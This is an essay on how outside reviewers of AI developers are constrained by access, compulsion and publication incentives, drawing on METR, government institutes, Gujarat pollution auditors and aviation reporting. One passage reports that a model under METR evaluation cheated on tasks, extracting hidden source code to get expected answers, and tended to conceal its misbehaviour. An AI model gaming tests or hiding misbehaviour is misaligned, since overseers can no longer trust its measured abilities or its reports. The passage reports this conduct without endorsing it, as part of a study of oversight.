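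Reviewers differ both in whether they can compel information and in whether they publish, and all four combinations occur. The NRC can compel information and publishes, while bank examiners can compel it but mostly don't publish. METR can't compel information but publishes, and the agencies working under the executive order can't compel it and have published no assessments. Eight cases picked for their differences can show that compulsory powers and publication don't always occur together, but not that they are unrelated.

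The bad news that consent-based reviewers have published has mostly been of a few convenient kinds: a weakness the whole industry shared, an accident outsiders had already noticed, or problems with the model of a Chinese developer that had given no access. The NRC and the FDA, by contrast, routinely publish everyday failings at ordinary plants. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest equivalent among consent-based reviews, and METR has been doing them for little more than a year.

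### What publishing costs the reviewer

A calculation illustrates how a reviewer's need for access could affect what it publishes. The numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has measured them.

Let V be the value to the reviewer of seeing one unreleased model. Future models count for less, because the reviewer may lose its funding or its mandate before they arrive, so multiply the value by d, a number between 0 and 1, for each model it has to wait. The next model is then worth dV today, the one after it d²V, and so on. The whole series adds up to dV/(1 − d). If publishing an adverse finding ends access with probability p, the expected cost of publishing is

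p × dV/(1 − d).

With V = 1 and d = 0.8, all future access is worth 4, four times the value of seeing one model now. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer will shut the reviewer out for publishing, the expected loss is 1.2; at 5 per cent, it is 0.2. A reviewer that puts the public benefit of a finding at 0.5 would publish if the chance of being shut out were below 12.5 per cent, so it would publish at 5 per cent but not at 30.

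The calculation also suggests that softening a report is a bigger danger than withholding it. Suppose a blunt report would do good worth 1.0 but carries a 20 per cent risk of exclusion, for an expected loss of 0.8. A vague report would do good worth 0.4 but carries only a 2 per cent risk, for an expected loss of 0.08. The vague report then has the higher net value, 0.32 against 0.2. A reviewer could reason this way in good faith, because it wants to keep access to protect the public from later models.

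If three other developers each have a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing access because of what the reviewer published about the first, they add 0.6 to the reviewer's expected loss. A reviewer with many partners has more to lose from a single report, although it could also more easily survive losing one of them.

In METR's early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of the companies had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR was unusually frank in acknowledging that its reliance on good relations with the companies affected both the pilot's design and smaller judgements along the way. Any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and mentioned them only if it thought they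 were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. The reluctance to compare companies hurts readers more, because a customer choosing between two models mainly wants to know which is worse. All of this fits the calculation quite well, since METR kept its main conclusions and gave way on details, where each concession seemed to give up little.

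METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a reviewer can publish even on restrictive terms. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. On 26 June, the day the model's limited release began, METR still reported that it had detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

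The cheating made the main measurement unreliable, which was the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and considered neither figure robust. METR also said that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour, but was reassured that OpenAI had detected such incidents and shared them.

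OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It checked only for confidential material, under an informal understanding, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. Even so, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Either side can abandon an informal understanding, and this one has not yet been tested by a finding that would have stopped a launch.

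### How likely a developer is to retaliate

There is no public record of a developer shutting out a reviewer over an adverse report. By autumn 2026, developers had had at least five opportunities to do so: the 2024 American and British jailbreak results for Claude, METR's May 2026 criticism of Anthropic's risk report, its June evaluation of GPT-5.6, its August account of the Hugging Face break-in, and the UK institute's incident report the same month. In each case the developer seems to have kept working with the reviewer.

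That is encouraging, but five cases are too few to be conclusive. If each report carried a 30 per cent chance of exclusion, there would still be about a 17 per cent chance that none of the five led to it (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The five are also not a representative sample, because reviewers presumably publish when they expect no retaliation. A developer can also retaliate quietly by sending the next model late or answering fewer questions.

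Retaliation is less likely when a company has publicly promised to admit evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in September 2026, because expelling one after a bad report will make it look as though it has something to hide. This works only if outsiders learn of the expulsion, so the silent exit in METR's pilot weakened the protection. A developer also has less reason to retaliate against a reviewer known for bluntness, because that reviewer's approval is more convincing than approval from one that approves everything.

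Customers can help protect evaluators' access by requiring outside testing before they buy. If a bank or hospital makes a METR report a condition of purchase, the developer has a commercial reason to keep giving METR access. Regulators can also help. The EU AI Office has already asked developers about outside evaluators' access, so a company that cut off critical evaluators might have to explain its decision to the Office.

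Compulsory access removes this deterrent to publishing, since p falls to zero if the company can't withdraw access. But laws may still forbid officials to publish. A bank examiner doesn't have to fear losing access to a bank, for example, but would risk jail for releasing a report on it. The calculation also leaves out pressure from senior officials. If White House officials did tell the US institute to pause its public reports in June 2026, a legal right to see every model would not have protected it from that instruction.

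### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a theory of why companies might reveal bad news voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a paper of the same year, argued that sellers disclose because buyers will treat a seller's silence as a bad sign.

Suppose four developers have had their models tested for safety, with scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Buyers know the four scores but not which developer got which. If none of them publishes, buyers assume each scored the average, 60, so the developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. Buyers then assume that the other two average 40, so the one with 50 publishes too. Everyone can now work out that the last developer scored 30, and the public knows all four results even though nobody was forced to publish.

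The argument holds only if sellers cannot lie, disclosure costs little and buyers pay attention. Buyers must also know when a seller is withholding something, which *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* identifies as a key assumption.

That last condition fails for AI testing. Suppose each developer has only a 50 per cent chance of having a test result, and buyers can't tell who has one. Developers with results of 90 or 70 still publish them. But the silent developers now include untested ones, which average 60, as well as those hiding a 50 or a 30, so buyers estimate a silent developer's score at about 53. A developer with a 50 therefore gains about 3 points by keeping quiet, and one with a 30 gains about 23.

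The British government does not say which models it has received, which protects developers that stay silent. The FDA's secrecy about rejected applications once protected drug companies in the same way.

A public list of requests would help considerably with this problem. Once any model above a certain size was on sale, the institute could publish whether it had asked for access before release and whether the company had agreed. The list would not need to include test results. It would work only if customers cared about refusals. A refusal might have an innocent explanation, but the company would have to provide it.

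Forcing developers to publish all their own results may discourage them from testing, unless the law also requires the tests. A list of the reviewer's requests avoids this problem, because a developer can't improve its entry by not running tests.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on reviewers who depend on the companies they review comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what would happen if auditors no longer depended on the factories for their work (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

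They studied all 473 plants subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and assigned about half of them at random to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000, which was often less than the measurements would have cost.
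- Staff from engineering colleges revisited the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

Auditors under the old system often reported false readings. The researchers also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants that had stayed under that system. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

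Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly for plants that had not hired it, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate figures. Some false reporting continued. For particles, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

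The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues thought they reinforced one another. Repeat measurements alone, for example, would do little if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor more work.

Developers do not pay the US or UK institute, so the most obvious source of bias in the Gujarat audits is absent. Access can be seen as a payment in kind, but the experiment did not test reviewers whose only reward was access. The audits were also compulsory, and a plant that submitted none risked closure. The experiment therefore shows how to make auditors more honest where companies must accept one, but not what companies would do if they could turn a stricter auditor away.

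It applies much better to private auditors. Under the House bill of July 2026, developers would choose and pay the firms that audit them each year, much as the plants did under the old system. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is more commercial than its arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and accepts that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

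In a Gujarat-style system for AI, a public body would assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a levy on all developers. A second team would repeat some of the tests. The system would be expensive, and there may not be enough qualified evaluators to assign at random. Repeating tests would also be harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, because evaluators haven't agreed on what to measure. But even occasional repeats by a rival team would give evaluators a reason not to be too lenient.

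### The case against compulsion

People volunteer less information to someone who can punish them. This is the most serious objection to compulsory powers, and the best-known evidence for it comes from aviation.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began collecting the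 reports instead.

NASA removes the names from the reports and puts a large selection of them in a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA has received more than two million reports. Nobody knows how many of the people who filed them would have reported to the FAA anyway, and the reports can't be used to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. Still, the FAA already had strong powers and decided that it would learn more if another agency collected the reports.

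The scheme is a weaker argument against compulsion than it first appears, because it protects individual pilots, not airlines, and the public can read their reports. It also depends on the FAA's powers, since the FAA can only waive penalties that it could otherwise impose. An AI version would let an engineer report a near miss to a body outside the company without risking her job or a lawsuit, but it would not keep the developer's test results secret. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 suggest that such a channel is missing, whichever account of them is right.

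Compulsion has other drawbacks. A company compelled to answer may answer only what the regulator asked. Like the operator of a nuclear plant, it may also gain nothing by looking for further problems. Lawyers will also replace engineers in some of the conversations. Soon after the EU AI Office sent its first requests, one lawyer analysed what it meant that the letters were called "simple".

Delay is a particular problem for AI. The EU's slow case against X suggests that a regulator could fine a developer long after the model is out of date, and the developer could also challenge each demand for information in court. Voluntary testers had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release without these delays.

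These drawbacks are real, but purely voluntary review has drawbacks too. When the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered proved insufficient, the EU AI Office followed up with formal requests, which a reviewer without compulsory powers could not have done.

### Cooperation with sanctions in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that regulators should combine persuasion with sanctions. The regulator begins with a conversation and moves to warnings, fines and finally closure only if the company won't cooperate. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes this as a pyramid, where most of the work happens at the wide base and coercion is at the narrow top.

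The sanctions matter even when nobody uses them, because a company that knows the regulator can go further has a reason to settle matters early. Braithwaite's earlier article, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, called such regulators "Benign Big Guns" and argued that they can speak more softly because they carry big sticks. It also stressed that they need a range of lesser sanctions. Companies know that a regulator whose only sanction is closure will seldom dare to use it.

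Some evidence supports the theory. Braithwaite lists studies he thinks support it, beginning with a review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues. That review found that regular inspections combined with education may reduce corporate offending, and that a mixture of measures probably works better than any single one. This supports having several tools, but it doesn't show that regulators must climb the pyramid in order.

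The cases in the table had mixed results. At Davis-Besse, the threat of an order quickly produced a compromise, though a poor one. Silicon Valley Bank is a clear failure, because its examiners had nearly every step of the pyramid available and stayed near the bottom until the bank collapsed. A sanction doesn't deter anyone if everyone expects it to go unused, and regulators often find it difficult to escalate because each step requires an official to admit that the last one didn't work and to defend the next one to her superiors.

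American AI policy has the opposite fault, with very little between the US institute's non-binding requests and an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Companies can respond sensibly to escalating enforcement only if they know what the steps are.

Britain lacks the top of the enforcement pyramid and nearly all of the middle. The institute's usefulness to companies may well explain why most of them cooperate, as its minister argues, but it doesn't help when a company refuses. The theory would also predict that even willing companies will give somewhat less than they would if the institute had compulsory powers in reserve.

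Even a well-run pyramid may not lead to much publication. Regulators often reward cooperation with secrecy. American bank regulators keep their informal orders private, and the audit regulator never publishes its criticism of a firm's procedures if the firm fixes them within a year. If most problems are settled at the base of the pyramid, the public will hear little about them. Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing public interest groups into the regulatory process, so that someone else knows what the regulator and the company have agreed. For AI, that might mean giving a parliamentary committee, or a few security-cleared scientists from outside government, the right to read full test reports. The Financial Conduct Authority did something similar when it let two barristers compare its summary of the Royal Bank of Scotland report with the original.

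### Why a lack of bad news proves little

The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and published few of them. A reviewer can have innocent reasons for publishing few adverse findings, so this doesn't prove that the institute was hiding bad results about its partners.

A reviewer may not publish a finding because the developer fixed the problem before release. The UK institute passes vulnerabilities to developers so that they can do this, and a report on a flaw that never reached customers would be mostly of historical interest. The finding may also be classified, as a working method for building a weapon should be, or too uncertain to publish. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. A more timid evaluator could have looked at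 the low end of that range and reported nothing.

A reviewer may also have found nothing because it didn't look hard enough. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. A small team with a few days and an unfinished model will miss a great deal, and if it reports no problems, readers can't tell whether there were none or the team missed them.

The UK institute's testers defeated the safeguards of every system they tried, so each had weaknesses to report. But outsiders can't tell which weaknesses the developers repaired, which the institute withheld for security, and which it played down to avoid a quarrel.

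The number of tests also matters. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw that a competent tester would find. The chance that six tested models in a row have no such flaw is 53 per cent (0.9⁶), but for forty in a row it is only about 1.5 per cent (0.9⁴⁰). A reader who sees six clean reports can't judge whether they are typical without knowing whether there were six tests or forty.

Better records could help readers tell these explanations apart. METR published two versions of its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, which let readers see that Anthropic was repairing its argument and that METR had not quietly dropped its objection. A government institute could do the same for a flaw in a model by keeping dated records of its first findings, the developer's response and the result of a second test, then publishing them once the flaw was fixed. The records would also show if the second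 test never took place or if the model went on sale before it.

Security is a harder case, because the reviewer can't publish the information it is withholding. It can still publish how many findings it has withheld, on what legal ground, and when it will review them again. METR's rule that it may disclose the existence of redactions works in a similar way, but METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions in November 2026 were difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered. In such cases, somebody with clearance has to read the full text and say whether the secrecy is justified.

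To judge whether a reviewer looks hard enough, outsiders would need to know how long it had the model, which version it received, and which planned tests it could not run. In a more direct check, adapted from Gujarat, a developer or a second evaluator could plant a known flaw in a test version of a model and see whether the reviewer finds it. A reviewer that misses most planted flaws has probably missed real ones, so its clean reports deserve little weight.

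Drafts show where reviewers softened a conclusion. If an institute kept every draft and every comment from the developer and from ministers, an inspector general or a parliamentary committee could see whether a conclusion changed after new evidence or after informal pressure. The institute must keep these records but need not publish them. Congress's auditors looked for a record of the NRC's decisive meeting on Davis-Besse and found none.
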